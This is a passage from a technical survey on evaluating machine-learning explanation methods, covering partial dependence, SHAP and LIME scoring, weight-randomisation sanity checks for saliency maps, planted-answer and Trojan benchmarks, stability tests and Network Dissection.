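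Some methods produce curves directly. A *partial dependence plot* (PDP) sets one feature to a given value in every row, leaves the other features as they are, and averages the model's predictions. *Accumulated local effects* (ALE) does something similar but makes only small changes, so that the altered rows stay realistic. SHAP and LIME explain single inputs, so Selbæk and Hammer sort the inputs into bins by feature value and average the attributions in each bin. They warn against the shortcut of summing the SHAP explanation of each nearby row and interpolating between the sums. The SHAP values of a row always add up to that row's prediction minus the average prediction, so how that total is divided among the features doesn't affect the result, and an invented explanation with the same total would score just as well.

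They first checked whether the score responds to the explanation at all. On 13 real datasets with four kinds of model, they shuffled the values along each curve, which keeps the sizes of the effects but destroys their link to the feature.

| Method | $R^2$, intact | $R^2$, shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 |
| ALE | 0.713 | −0.741 |
| PDP | 0.702 | −0.654 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 |

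The scores collapse, as they should, whereas infidelity failed to detect a shuffled explanation in Selbæk and Hammer's comparison of existing scores. LIME scored low partly because its explanations, though the right shape, were too small in magnitude. When Selbæk and Hammer scaled each curve by a fitted factor, LIME's score rose to 0.762, while SHAP's rose less, to 0.823.

The ranking of SHAP and PDP depends on the data $D$ as much as on the methods, so SHAP's lead doesn't show that it is the better method in general. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are statistically independent, the summed PDP curves are the best possible approximation of the model by a sum of one-feature curves. On five synthetic datasets with independent features, SHAP did slightly worse than PDP every time, by 0.005 on average. On the real datasets, where features are correlated, SHAP did better on 12 of 13,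 by 0.096 on average.

Correlation between features makes PDP less accurate because setting one feature to a new value in every row produces combinations that rarely occur. Deletion tests have the same problem. The size of the effect depends on the model. On synthetic data with a feature correlation of 0.85, the summed PDP curves reproduced a random forest with an $R^2$ of 0.905 but a neural network with only 0.541. Selbæk and Hammer suspect that the forest's predictions stay within the range it learned while the network extrapolates wildly, though they did not test this directly.

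In a control experiment, Selbæk and Hammer binned the model's own predictions in the same way, without using any explanation, so each curve recorded only the average prediction for each range of feature values. With a factor fitted to each curve, the control reached an average $R^2$ of 0.781, against 0.805 for PDP, 0.806 for ALE and 0.823 for SHAP. Most of the score is therefore available to someone who knows only how the predictions vary with each feature, including, as with AXE, features the model never uses. Selbæk and Hammer take the remaining gap, which is statistically significant for SHAP and PDP, as proof that the explanations matter and not the binning.

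Ju and colleagues' complaint also applies here. A score based on adding up one-feature curves favours methods whose output is close to such curves, and the theorem shows which method scores best when features are independent. An explanation that correctly reported "either $x_1$ or $x_2$ is enough" would not include a curve to add.

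## Testing an explanation method on altered models and planted answers

Perturbation tests alter only the input, but experimenters can also alter the model. They can erase what it has learned and check whether the explanations change, or make it rely on a chosen feature and check whether the explanations identify that feature. Neither check requires anyone to judge which parts of a photograph should matter.

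### Randomising the weights

A network's weights hold what it learned in training, so an explanation of the network should change when someone overwrites them. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this requirement in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers and recomputing the heatmaps for the same images. In the main version, cascading randomisation, they started at the output layer and moved towards the input until every weight was random. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a large classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs. They also randomised single layers while keeping the others intact, with similar results.

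Four measures compared each new heatmap with the original. Two were rank correlations between pixels, one using the signed attributions and the other using only their sizes. The third, the *structural similarity index* (SSIM), compares the maps patch by patch, and the fourth correlates the directions of their edges.

| Method | How it makes the map | After randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Takes the derivative of the class score for each pixel | Map changes: passes |
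| GradCAM | Weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their gradients | Map changes: passes |
| Guided backpropagation | Computes the gradient, but sets negative values to zero at each unit on the way back | Map hardly changes: fails |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the GradCAM and guided backpropagation maps | Map hardly changes: fails |
| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | Multiply gradients by the input, or by its distance from a blank image | Signs change, visible shape remains |

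The result in the last row is mixed. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized, and the correlation of absolute values stayed high, but the correlation of signed values fell to zero almost at once. The outline survives because the gradient is multiplied by the image itself. In an image of a handwritten digit, for example, the black background pixels are zero, so the product there is zero whatever the gradient. Even a clear pass can depend on the measure of similarity. GradCAM passed, but by SSIM its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

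In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until they fitted more than 95 per cent of the training set. These networks had memorised the shuffled labels, and their accuracy on new images was no better than chance. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a digit's strokes as evidence for the network's answer.

The team compared the failing methods to an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using any model. Its output looks very much like a guided backpropagation map. They also explained why an untrained network's heatmap would show edges. In a network with one convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends on which of the units around it are active. Edges stand out because they produce a different pattern of active units from the one that all uniform regions share.

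### What a pass establishes

For the linear model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient method correctly returns $(w_1, w_2)$. A faulty method that returned $(w_2, w_1)$ would also pass the test, because its output changes with the weights, even though it assigns each feature's influence to the other. Passing therefore shows that an explanation depends on the model, but not that it is correct.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) accordingly describes the check as a necessary condition, which even the most naive method should meet. Some researchers treat passing it as stronger evidence than that. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the check to the heatmaps of a new image classifier and finds low similarity after randomisation. It takes this as a sign that the marked regions are "indeed what the model sees", but heatmaps made of noise would also have given low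 similarity.

### Whether a good method can fail

If the test is a necessary condition, failing it should at least be decisive. Later critics dispute this as well.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the task confounds comparisons between heatmaps from trained and untrained networks. An image from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, contains only a digit, so an untrained network may respond mainly to the digit, as a trained one should. The two heatmaps would then agree even if the explanation method had no fault. ImageNet photographs, which usually show one centred object, may have a milder form of the same problem.

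They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should attend to something an untrained one would not single out. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit image, then trained one network to identify what had been added and another to identify the digit. Both networks reached 99 per cent accuracy. In another task, they placed two small photographs side by side, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation marked the relevant object in both tasks, and its maps differed clearly from those for random networks.

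These experiments refute the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model altogether. They give less reason to trust it on ordinary photographs, where it still produces nearly the same map for a trained and an untrained network. Yona and Greenfeld also judged the maps by eye from examples, although they knew what a correct map should mark. They agree that nobody should use a method that is independent of the model, but they worry that, with a carefully chosen task, so many methods pass that the test hardly distinguishes between them.

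*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) examines the network instead of the task. Randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones unchanged. The network can be written as $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the intact lower layers and $g$ is the randomised upper ones. If $\phi$ does not respond to a patch of grass, no $g$ can respond to it either. A faithful heatmap should therefore give the grass a value near zero both before and after randomisation, but this agreement counts against the method in the test.

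Strongly active units have a similar effect. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed the first randomised layer, and every unit in one group is ten times as active as those in the other. By Binder and colleagues' formula, the weaker group has only about a 3 per cent chance of contributing more under random weights. The image regions behind the stronger group therefore tend to dominate the output whatever the new weights are. Many modern networks have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the layer's output. When the team randomised one layer of ResNet-34, which has these connections, the network's class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones. Because the network had changed so little, a faithful explanation of it should have stayed nearly the same.

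### Noise and the ranking of methods

Researchers have also used the test to rank methods, treating lower similarity as better. Binder and colleagues show why this goes wrong with SSIM. Part of the index for a pair of patches $A$ and $B$ is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. For unrelated noise the covariance is zero and the fraction almost vanishes. A method that returned random dots would therefore get nearly the best possible score. Gradients in deep networks vary from pixel to pixel much as noise does, which gives gradient maps an advantage unrelated to their accuracy.

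The team supports this with a deletion test on 1,000 ImageNet images, using blurred patches as the filler. Guided backpropagation and several variants of *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network in shares, clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. But guided backpropagation does much worse than all three in tests that randomise the model's weights.

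The clash alone doesn't show which test is at fault. The winner of a deletion test can change with the filler, as Ju and colleagues found for text, and most of Binder's team helped to invent LRP. But the arguments about noise and intact layers don't depend on the comparison, and they justify the team's advice to use the randomisation test only to check whether the weights affect the explanation at all.

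Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test to support finer comparisons. They randomise from the input upwards, so that no lower layers remain intact, and they propose two new scores. *Smooth MPRT* (MPRT stands for "model parameter randomisation test") averages a method's heatmaps over 50 noisy copies of the image before measuring similarity. Gradient-based methods did worse under it, as the argument about noise predicts. Most of the difference between methods remained, with the largest gap in SSIM shrinking from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on another. SmoothGrad consists of exactly this averaging, so the score evaluates a smoothed version of each method rather than the method itself.

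*Efficient MPRT* drops the similarity measure. It sorts the attribution values in a heatmap into bins, computes the entropy $\xi$ of the resulting histogram, and records the relative rise after full randomisation:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original heatmap and $\hat{e}$ is the one for the random network. The idea is that an explanation of a random network should look less orderly. A method that returns noise for both networks now scores about 0, which is an improvement. However, a histogram does not record where in the image the values lie, so moving a good method's attributions to the wrong pixels, using the same rearrangement every time, would not change $q$. Efficient MPRT therefore remains a test of dependence on the weights. No method was consistently best by this score across two ImageNet networks and two smaller tasks.

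### Planting the answer in the data

To test whether an explanation is right, an experimenter needs to know what the model uses. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) controlled the training images for this purpose. Their benchmark, BAM, contains 100,000 photographs of scenes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, each with a cut-out object pasted in. It covers every combination of ten kinds of scene and ten kinds of object. Yang and Kim trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. A pasted dog should matter much more to the object network than to the scene network, although both receive the same picture.

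They tested this by removing either the object or the scene from the test images and measuring accuracy again. Guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy.

| Test images | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object pasted into scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |
| Object on a grey background | 93.1% | 9.8% |

An explanation method's *model contrast score* is the average attribution it gives to the object's pixels in the object network minus the same average in the scene network, so higher is better. GradCAM and TCAV scored best. TCAV, which Kim had helped to develop, measures a network's sensitivity to a whole concept, such as "dog", instead of to single pixels. The *input dependence rate* uses only the scene network and is the share of images in which the pasted object gets less attribution than the scenery it covers. Higher is again better, because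 the covered scenery was more useful to that network. GradCAM and the plain gradient did best on this measure, although the plain gradient had a low contrast score. A method can therefore be good at giving an irrelevant object less attribution even if it does poorly at showing how much more that object matters to another network.

Yang and Kim also trained ten scene networks, varying how many kinds of scene contained a dog in training, from one for the first network to all ten for the last. The fewer kinds of scene had dogs, the more useful a dog should be as a clue. They tested this on bamboo forests, which always had a dog in training. Removing the dog lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 percentage points when dogs had appeared in up to six kinds of scene, and by at most 2 points when they had appeared in seven or more. TCAV and GradCAM tracked the loss of accuracy most closely. But because the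 dog's planted importance fell abruptly rather than gradually, a method could do well by separating two groups of networks, without detecting finer differences.

Another BAM score seems less reliable. Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until adding it left the network's output almost unchanged, then checked whether the attribution to that region stayed the same. For most methods other than GradCAM and the gradient, it rose considerably in over 80 per cent of images. They count these rises as false explanations. But the output can stay the same because some parts of the dog raise it while others lower it. Yang and Kim kept only positive attributions, so a method that correctly identified both effects could still be counted as wrong.

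*Trojan* tests plant a more artificial clue. The experimenter stamps a mark, such as a small yellow square, on some training images and gives them all the same label, so that the network learns to return that label whenever the mark appears. The experimenter then checks whether the heatmap covers the mark. If adding the mark to new images switches the prediction, the network uses the mark, but it may not use all of it. If one corner of the square is enough to trigger the label, a heatmap that highlights only that corner is correct but overlaps poorly with the full square.

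Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) found this kind of mismatch throughout the benchmarks for graph neural networks, which take nodes and connecting edges as input, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A typical benchmark plants a small pattern of edges in larger graphs, trains a network to recognise it and scores an explanation by how well it recovers the planted edges. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* describes five pitfalls, four of which can make a correct explanation score badly. The network may treat one class as its default, so that inputs of that class contain no evidence to find. It may need only part of the pattern to answer correctly. It may be too poorly trained to have found the pattern, or its architecture may process the graph in a way that does not single out the planted edges. The fifth pitfall can make a wrong explanation score well, because the planted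 edges may be so easy to guess, for instance if they lie close to the node in question, that a rule can recover them without using the network. Faber and colleagues proposed three new benchmarks, but others have avoided the problem by controlling the model itself.

### Building the answer into the model

OpenXAI, a benchmark by Agarwal, Krishna and colleagues (2022), includes tests on logistic regression, a model that multiplies each input by a coefficient, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability. The benchmark treats the coefficients as the right answer. They come from the trained model, so it doesn't matter whether training found the rule that generated the data. One score, *feature agreement*, is the share of top-ranked features that the explanation and the coefficients have in common. Related scores also require the same order or the same signs.

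Even when the whole model is known, the right explanation depends on what the explanation should mean. Suppose a logistic regression has coefficients 0.7 and 0.3 and the input is $(0.1, 1)$. A small change in the first feature has more effect than an equal change in the second. But relative to a blank input of $(0, 0)$, the first feature adds only $0.07$ to the sum, while the second adds $0.3$. Integrated Gradients reports such contributions, so the benchmark would score it as wrong for ranking the second feature higher. The gradient method must get a perfect score for ranks and signs, because the gradient of a logistic regression is always its coefficients times a positive number.

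Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, add that such scores are too coarse. A model with coefficients 0.7 and 0.3 relies more on the first feature than one with 0.5 and 0.3, yet a given explanation gets the same agreement scores for both models, because only the order and signs count. They also object that one list of coefficients serves as the answer for every input, although the explanations are supposed to be about particular inputs. This objection is weaker, because if an explanation describes how strongly the sum reacts to each feature, the answer for a linear model is the same for every input.

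*XAI-Units* (2025) extends the approach to neural networks by pairing datasets with networks whose mechanism the designers know. Different pairs isolate different kinds of behaviour, such as features that interact, effects that cancel out and sudden jumps in the output. The design is based on unit tests in software engineering, which check one function at a time. A failure therefore helps identify the kind of model on which an explanation method breaks down, which an average result over photographs cannot do.

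The designer of a handcrafted network knows what it computes but still has to decide which attribution to count as correct. The small model $0.8\max(x_1,x_2) + 0.2x_3$, used earlier to compare deletion scores, is easy to build by hand because $\max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \max(x_1 - x_2, 0)$ and neural networks commonly use units that compute $\max(z, 0)$. Removing features one at a time and computing Shapley values gave different attributions for this model, though both follow correctly from the same known mechanism. A benchmark that accepts only one of them tests whether a method shares its definition of attribution, as well as whether the method is accurate.

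### Two readings of a low score

When an explanation doesn't match the answer planted in the data, either the explanation method or the model may be at fault. In the graph benchmarks that Faber and colleagues criticise, researchers blame the method. Sundar and Colwell (2020), in *Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening*, blame the model for the same kind of mismatch. Virtual screening uses a model to pick out molecules that are likely to bind to a given protein. Sundar and Colwell labelled molecules using their own binding rules, which required certain chemical fragments, and trained models on the labels. The models performed very well, but the attributions missed some fragments in the rules and included others that did not belong. They concluded that the models had learned the wrong rule despite their accuracy.

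Their reading is plausible, because fragments tend to occur together and a model can often predict binding from only some of them. High accuracy is then poor evidence that the model uses the planted rule. But the attributions would also fail to match the rule if the model had learned it and the attribution method was wrong. Three further checks can help distinguish these explanations.

| Check | If the model is at fault | If the method is at fault |
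|---|---|---|
| Change only the planted feature in new inputs | Predictions depart from the rule | Predictions follow the rule |
| Apply the same method to a model with the rule built in | The explanation is correct | The explanation is wrong again |
| Retrain on data in which shortcuts no longer work | The explanation moves closer to the rule | The mismatch remains |

For the virtual-screening models, the most direct evidence would come from testing them on molecules that contain all but one of the required fragments. If a model still predicts binding, it isn't applying the rule, and this can be shown without an explanation method. Yang and Kim made a comparable check when they removed objects and scenes. Sundar and Colwell did a partial version of the check by retraining with added non-binding molecules that share fragments with the binding ones. The attributions then missed fewer of the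 required fragments, which supports their reading of the missed fragments. They trace most of the wrongly included fragments to correlations in the molecular data, which the added molecules did not remove.

The three checks can also give mixed results, since a model may have learned half the rule and the method may misreport that half. A single score for overlap with the planted answer is then of little use for judging either the model or the method.

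### Models that predict almost alike

A *Rashomon set* is a group of models that make nearly the same predictions but may reach them in different ways. A bank might have two equally accurate credit models, only one of which relies on the applicant's sex. Explanations would be most valuable here, because the bank cannot use accuracy to choose between the models. Rawal and colleagues say that any score for explanations in this setting should favour different explanations for models that use different mechanisms. It should also favour the same explanation for models that work in the same way on realistic inputs, even if they behave differently on artificial ones.

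Their experiment, presented at a workshop in January 2026, reuses the ten models from their earlier test of AXE and gets the same results. These models were built to fool LIME and SHAP by switching from the protected attribute to a foil only on the artificial inputs that the two methods generate. The experimenters wrote the competing explanations by hand, each naming a single feature as the important one, instead of running an explanation method. The experiment therefore compares scores and doesn't measure how well LIME, SHAP or any other method tells models apart.

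The test also covers only the requirement about models that work in the same way. An altered model and its original both use the protected attribute on realistic inputs, so the correct explanation is the same for both. For models with different mechanisms, Rawal and colleagues give the argument about linear coefficients but report no experiment.

AXE would be poorly suited to such an experiment because it uses only a model's outputs on existing rows of data. If two credit models give identical outputs on all those rows, AXE must give any explanation the same score for both, even if one model uses sex and the other uses a close proxy for it. Rawal and colleagues claim only that AXE can distinguish models in the set when their predictions differ. To distinguish models whose predictions match on the existing rows, an experimenter has to look inside them or find other inputs on which they disagree,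 and those inputs may have to be artificial.

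## Testing whether explanations stay the same under small changes

A stability test measures how far an explanation moves when the experimenter makes a change that seems not to matter, such as adding faint noise to a photograph or using a new random seed for the explanation method. A good explanation should stay the same in this test, whereas it should change in a randomisation test. Li and colleagues treat robustness and reliability as similar to trustworthiness or part of it, so they count stability in a method's favour in their taxonomy. Whether stability should count in a method's favour depends on what the experimenter keeps fixed.

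Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define *maximum sensitivity* as the largest change in the explanation within a distance $r$ of the input. Writing $E(f,x)$ for the explanation that method $E$ gives of model $f$ at input $x$:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max} = \max_{\|y-x\|\le r}\big\|E(f,y) - E(f,x)\big\|$$

They estimate it from random samples, which can miss the worst case but never overstate it. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, use an average instead. Their *stability* score draws inputs $x'$ from a neighbourhood $N_x$, and despite its name a lower score is better:

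$$S = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim N_x}\Big[\big\|E(f,x) - E(f,x')\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, leave the input alone and change the method's own settings.

| Measure | What changes | What stays fixed | How the changes are combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum sensitivity | The input, anywhere within distance $r$ | Model, method and settings | Largest change |
| Stability | The input, drawn at random from a neighbourhood | Model, method and settings | Average squared change |
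| Sensitivity to settings | One setting of the method, or its random seed | Model, input and the other settings | Average similarity to the explanation under reference settings |

The first two measures keep the model fixed but give it a new input, and the model may process that input differently.

### An exact method with a poor score

Suppose the models $g(x) = 10x$ and $f(x) = \sin(10x)$ are each explained by their exact derivative. At $x = 0$ both models output 0 and both derivatives are 10, so the explanations are identical. For $r = 0.1$, the maximum sensitivity for $g$ is 0, because its derivative is 10 everywhere. The derivative of $f$ is $10\cos(10x)$, which falls to $10\cos(1) \approx 5.4$ at $x = \pm 0.1$, so the maximum sensitivity for $f$ is about 4.6. The method makes no error in either case, so the difference comes entirely from the models.

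A method that always returned the same heatmap would get the best possible sensitivity score, 0, on any model and give no information about it. Yeh and colleagues make this point themselves, and add that an explanation may be sensitive simply because the model is. So they want to lower sensitivity only where this also lowers infidelity, which measures how badly an attribution predicts changes in the model's output.

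They do this by averaging explanations over nearby inputs, as SmoothGrad does. For $f$, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, SmoothGrad returns about 6.1 at $x = 0$ instead of 10, and the maximum sensitivity falls from 4.6 to 2.8. The smoothed value is an improvement if the reader wants a summary of the slopes around the point, but an error if they want the slope at the point itself.

On handwritten digits, the averaging reduced the gradient's maximum sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. But an attribution with lower infidelity doesn't always have lower sensitivity. On ImageNet photographs, Yeh and colleagues compared seven attributions, including one they had computed to minimize infidelity. It had the lowest infidelity of the seven but also the highest sensitivity, which made it the least stable.

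Smoothing can also hide real differences between models. Bansal and colleagues compared ResNet-50, an image classifier, with a "robust" version trained to withstand small adversarial changes to the pixels. The ordinary network's SmoothGrad maps became more similar to the robust network's plain gradient maps as they averaged over more noisy copies. The similarity rose by a factor of up to about 1.4, although neither network had changed.

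### Same label, different computation

An attack on explanations doesn't sample small changes at random, but searches for the one that alters the explanation most while leaving the model's label the same. Ghorbani and colleagues did this with images, and *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (Sinha, Chen and colleagues, 2021) did it with text. Its algorithm, ExplainFooler, takes a sentence's words in order of importance and tries up to 50 near-synonyms for each. It discards candidates that change the label or drift too far in meaning, and keeps the one that changes the explanation most. In attacks on Integrated Gradients and LIME, changing fewer than 10 per cent of the words on average lowered the rank correlation between the old and new word scores by over 20 per cent.

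When a small change to an input changes the explanation but not the predicted label, researchers usually conclude that the explanation method is fragile. Ju and colleagues list this inference as their third logic trap. A model can reach the same label for two similar inputs through different computations, and a faithful explanation must then differ between them.

The model $0.8\max(x_1,x_2) + 0.2x_3$ shows how this can happen. At $(1, 0.99, 1)$ its gradient is $(0.8, 0, 0.2)$, and at $(0.99, 1, 1)$ it is $(0, 0.8, 0.2)$. The inputs are almost the same and the output is 1 both times, yet the first two attributions swap. Both explanations are correct, because a different feature sets the maximum in each case. Shapley values would stay close to $(0.4, 0.4, 0.2)$ at both points. Two methods that are each correct by their own definition can therefore get very different stability scores on the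 same model.

An example from Sinha and colleagues fits this reading rather well. A classifier labels "a sometimes tedious film" negative with a confidence of 0.98. After three substitutions the label is still negative, but the confidence is only 0.57, so the model's response has changed. The first substitution, "exasperating" for "tedious", is harder to explain this way, because the confidence was still 0.97 while the centre of the attributions moved by 0.82 of a word position. Even so, the small model shows that a model's computation can change when its output doesn't.

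Keeping the label is a weak requirement. Ju and colleagues note that a two-class model that answered at random would keep its label half the time. To show that the computation can change even when the label does not, they trained a sentiment model in which an extractor picks 20 per cent of the words and a classifier sees only those. They then swapped words for synonyms, kept the prediction the same and searched for the smallest overlap between the old and new selections, counting synonyms as the same word. With 10 per cent of the words changed, 31.8 per cent of the sentences had a version whose selection shared no word with the original selection. With 20 per cent changed, 50.5 per cent did.

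The experiment shows that the trap is possible, but not how often published attacks fall into it. Ju and colleagues built a special kind of model that selects only two words from a ten-word sentence, so a complete change of selection is not that remarkable. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about two-part models also applies, since the extractor might have made the decision itself.

Sinha and colleagues ask whether the model or the method causes the fragility, so they included a model trained to resist word substitutions. They still found sentences that changed its explanations. But such training rewards a model for keeping its label, and the model may compute that label differently after a substitution. Ju and colleagues recommend the same kind of training for future tests, along with leaving out low-confidence predictions. Leaving out those predictions would exclude the sentence with three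 substitutions, but neither remedy would help with the small model.

Other attacks change the model instead of the input. Wang and colleagues added a second network to the model. This network favours no class, so the predictions stay the same, but it has very large gradients at chosen words. The combined model's gradients then point to those words. Ju and colleagues reply that someone who knew how the model was built would not be fooled. That is somewhat reassuring for a developer, but less so for an outside auditor whom the company doesn't allow to inspect the model.

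### Training the model to get a better score

Plumb and colleagues also measure *fidelity* in its narrower sense, as the average squared error of a small model $g$, such as LIME's, near an input. Lower is better:

$$F(f, g, N_x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim N_x}\big[(g(x') - f(x'))^2\big]$$

With $f$ fixed, this score can compare two explanation methods. Plumb and colleagues instead keep the methods fixed and change $f$. Their procedure, ExpO (Explanation-based Optimization), adds a penalty to the usual training loss. It samples points near each training input, fits a linear model to the network's outputs at those points, and penalises the squared error of the fit. The network learns to be nearly linear near each input, which makes it easier to describe with LIME.

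This often improved fidelity and stability by more than 50 per cent across seven regression datasets, for both LIME and MAPLE, a related method that learns its neighbourhoods from the data. Plumb and colleagues report that the smallest gains were around 25 per cent, but a few of their results are nearer 20. Prediction error fell on three datasets and stayed about the same on the others. On a dataset of hospital deaths, the scores improved by at least half with no loss of accuracy.

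LIME did not change, so the gains came from the network. On housing prices, the new network generally relied more on one feature and less on three others, so it also seems to use the data differently. In the notation $S(E, f, D, R)$, ExpO has the design of a model test because only $f$ varies, but its reference is the model's own outputs, which are normally used in method tests. So once the score becomes a training target, a good value may reflect either a good method or a model trained to be easy to explain.

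The stability version of ExpO shows this even more clearly, because its penalty only discourages the network's output from varying near each training input and doesn't involve explanations. On handwritten digits, the stability score of the gradient maps improved from 6.94 to 0.0008, while accuracy was 99 per cent with and without the penalty. Part of this improvement could come from smaller gradients, because the score squares differences without normalising them. Making every gradient ten times smaller would improve the score a hundredfold without changing the heatmap's pattern. However, Plumb and colleagues report that the maps also looked better, with more focus on particular pen strokes.

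They also tested whether explanations with better scores were more useful to people. Participants had to raise a model's predicted house price to a target range by changing one feature at a time, with a new explanation after each step. The 54 people in the final analysis needed an average of 8.00 steps with the ExpO-trained network and 11.45 with the ordinary one. When asked which explanations were more useful, 28 chose those for the ExpO network and 11 chose those for the ordinary one. These results support the claim that ExpO produces networks that are easier to work with through explanations of this kind, but they give no reason to trust LIME more on a network trained in the ordinary way.

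### Repeated runs on a fixed model and input

Bansal and colleagues tested LIME on 1,735 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers, two ordinary and two robust. When they reran it with a new random seed, the average structural similarity between the old and new heatmaps (1 means identical) was between 0.56 and 0.71, depending on the classifier. The photograph, the network and LIME's definition of importance were all the same, so the two heatmaps estimate the same quantity, and sampling error rather than the model explains the difference between them.

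The number of noisy copies in SmoothGrad works in a similar way, since more copies only make the average more precise. Smilkov and colleagues saw little difference beyond 50 copies. But when Bansal and colleagues compared maps from 50 copies with maps from 100 to 800 copies, they measured an average similarity of only 0.64 on one ordinary classifier and 0.79 on the other. The maps may therefore look stable to the eye even though their pixel values still change.

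Other settings change what the method measures. *Sliding Patch* covers one square of the image at a time and records the drop in the model's confidence. For a picture of a tennis ball 84 pixels wide, squares of 5, 17 and 29 pixels all gave blank heatmaps. These maps were unhelpful but correct, because covering so little of the ball hardly affected the prediction. Maps for small and large squares can therefore disagree without either being wrong. The number of patches into which LIME divides an image is another such setting. Varying it changed the average insertion score 130 times as much as varying the seed did.

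That comparison averaged results over all the photographs, but single explanations can be less stable. Across LIME seeds, the localisation error for an individual image, which measures how badly the heatmap locates the object, had a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.16 around a mean of about 0.3. These differences largely cancel out over a whole dataset, so a method can have a steady benchmark score even if its explanation of a single image changes from run to run.

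The size of these effects still depends on the model. *Meaningful Perturbation* searches for the smallest area it can blur to remove the model's confidence in a class. Its maps from different random starting points had an average similarity of 0.72 to 0.74 on the ordinary classifiers and about 0.95 on the robust ones, where the search settled much sooner. A result about sampling error on one model may therefore not carry over to another. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) also varies one or two settings at a time, but it tests methods that trace a prediction back to training examples, on three pairs of dataset and model.

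Of these tests, only repeating the run and changing settings that affect only precision give clean evidence about the method. Even these can only count against it, since a constant heatmap would also pass. Sensitivity to a setting such as patch size counts against a method if its users have no reason to prefer one value over another. Results from maximum sensitivity, the stability score and attacks on the input depend on both the method and the model. For methods that use random sampling, they also include variation between runs. Experimenters should therefore first run the method several times on the original input to measure this variation, because only larger changes can be a response to the changed input.

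## Comparing models by how well their explanations match human labels or other models

A researcher who trusts an explanation method can run it on several models and see which model's explanations best match what a person would expect. Three of the four model tests in Li and colleagues' taxonomy (Network Dissection, the Pointing Game and Consensus) work roughly like this, and the fourth compares the mistakes of models and people. All four can rank models, but it is less clear that the rankings measure interpretability.

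### Counting units that match a concept

A convolutional network consists of layers of *units*. Each unit scans the image for one pattern and returns a map of how strongly it responds at each place. Some units respond mainly to something people have a word for, such as lamps or bicycle wheels. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou et al., 2017) finds such units automatically and counts them to measure how interpretable a network is.

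Their reference is Broden, a collection of images labelled with 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. They run every image through the network and find, for each unit $k$, the threshold that its response exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all locations. They then enlarge the response map to the size of the image and keep the pixels above the threshold. This gives a mask $M_k(x)$ for each image $x$, which they compare with $L_c(x)$, the region labelled with concept $c$:

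$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

This *intersection over union* (IoU) is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one. Both numbers are summed over only the images that have some label of the concept's type, so an object is scored only on images with a labelled object. A unit counts as a detector of a concept if its IoU with that concept exceeds 0.04. If several concepts qualify, Bau and colleagues keep the one with the highest IoU. A layer's score is the number of different concepts that have a detector, so five units that detect lamps add only one to the score.

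Suppose only three images had labelled objects, and one unit responded to them as follows.

| Image | Pixels in the unit's mask | Pixels labelled "lamp" | In both | In at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small lamp | 100 | 100 | 80 | 120 |
| Large lamp | 200 | 4,000 | 60 | 4,140 |
| Chair, no lamp | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 400 | 4,100 | 140 | 4,360 |

The IoU for "lamp" is 140/4,360, or about 0.032, so the unit doesn't count as a lamp detector, even though it marks the small lamp quite accurately. The large lamp makes up most of the total, and the unit responds to very little of that lamp.

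The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. On the project page for *Network Dissection*, Bau and colleagues show ResNet units with IoU values from 0.087 to 0.293, so even their chosen examples overlap only partly with the concept. They report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the order of the networks. The 0.5 per cent threshold can also rule out detectors for common colours. Every pixel in Broden has a colour label, so the sums for a colour include all the images, and a unit's mask covers only about 0.5 per cent of that area. If a colour covered more than an eighth of all pixels, even a unit that responded only to that colour would have an IoU below about 0.005/0.125 = 0.04, and could not count as a detector.

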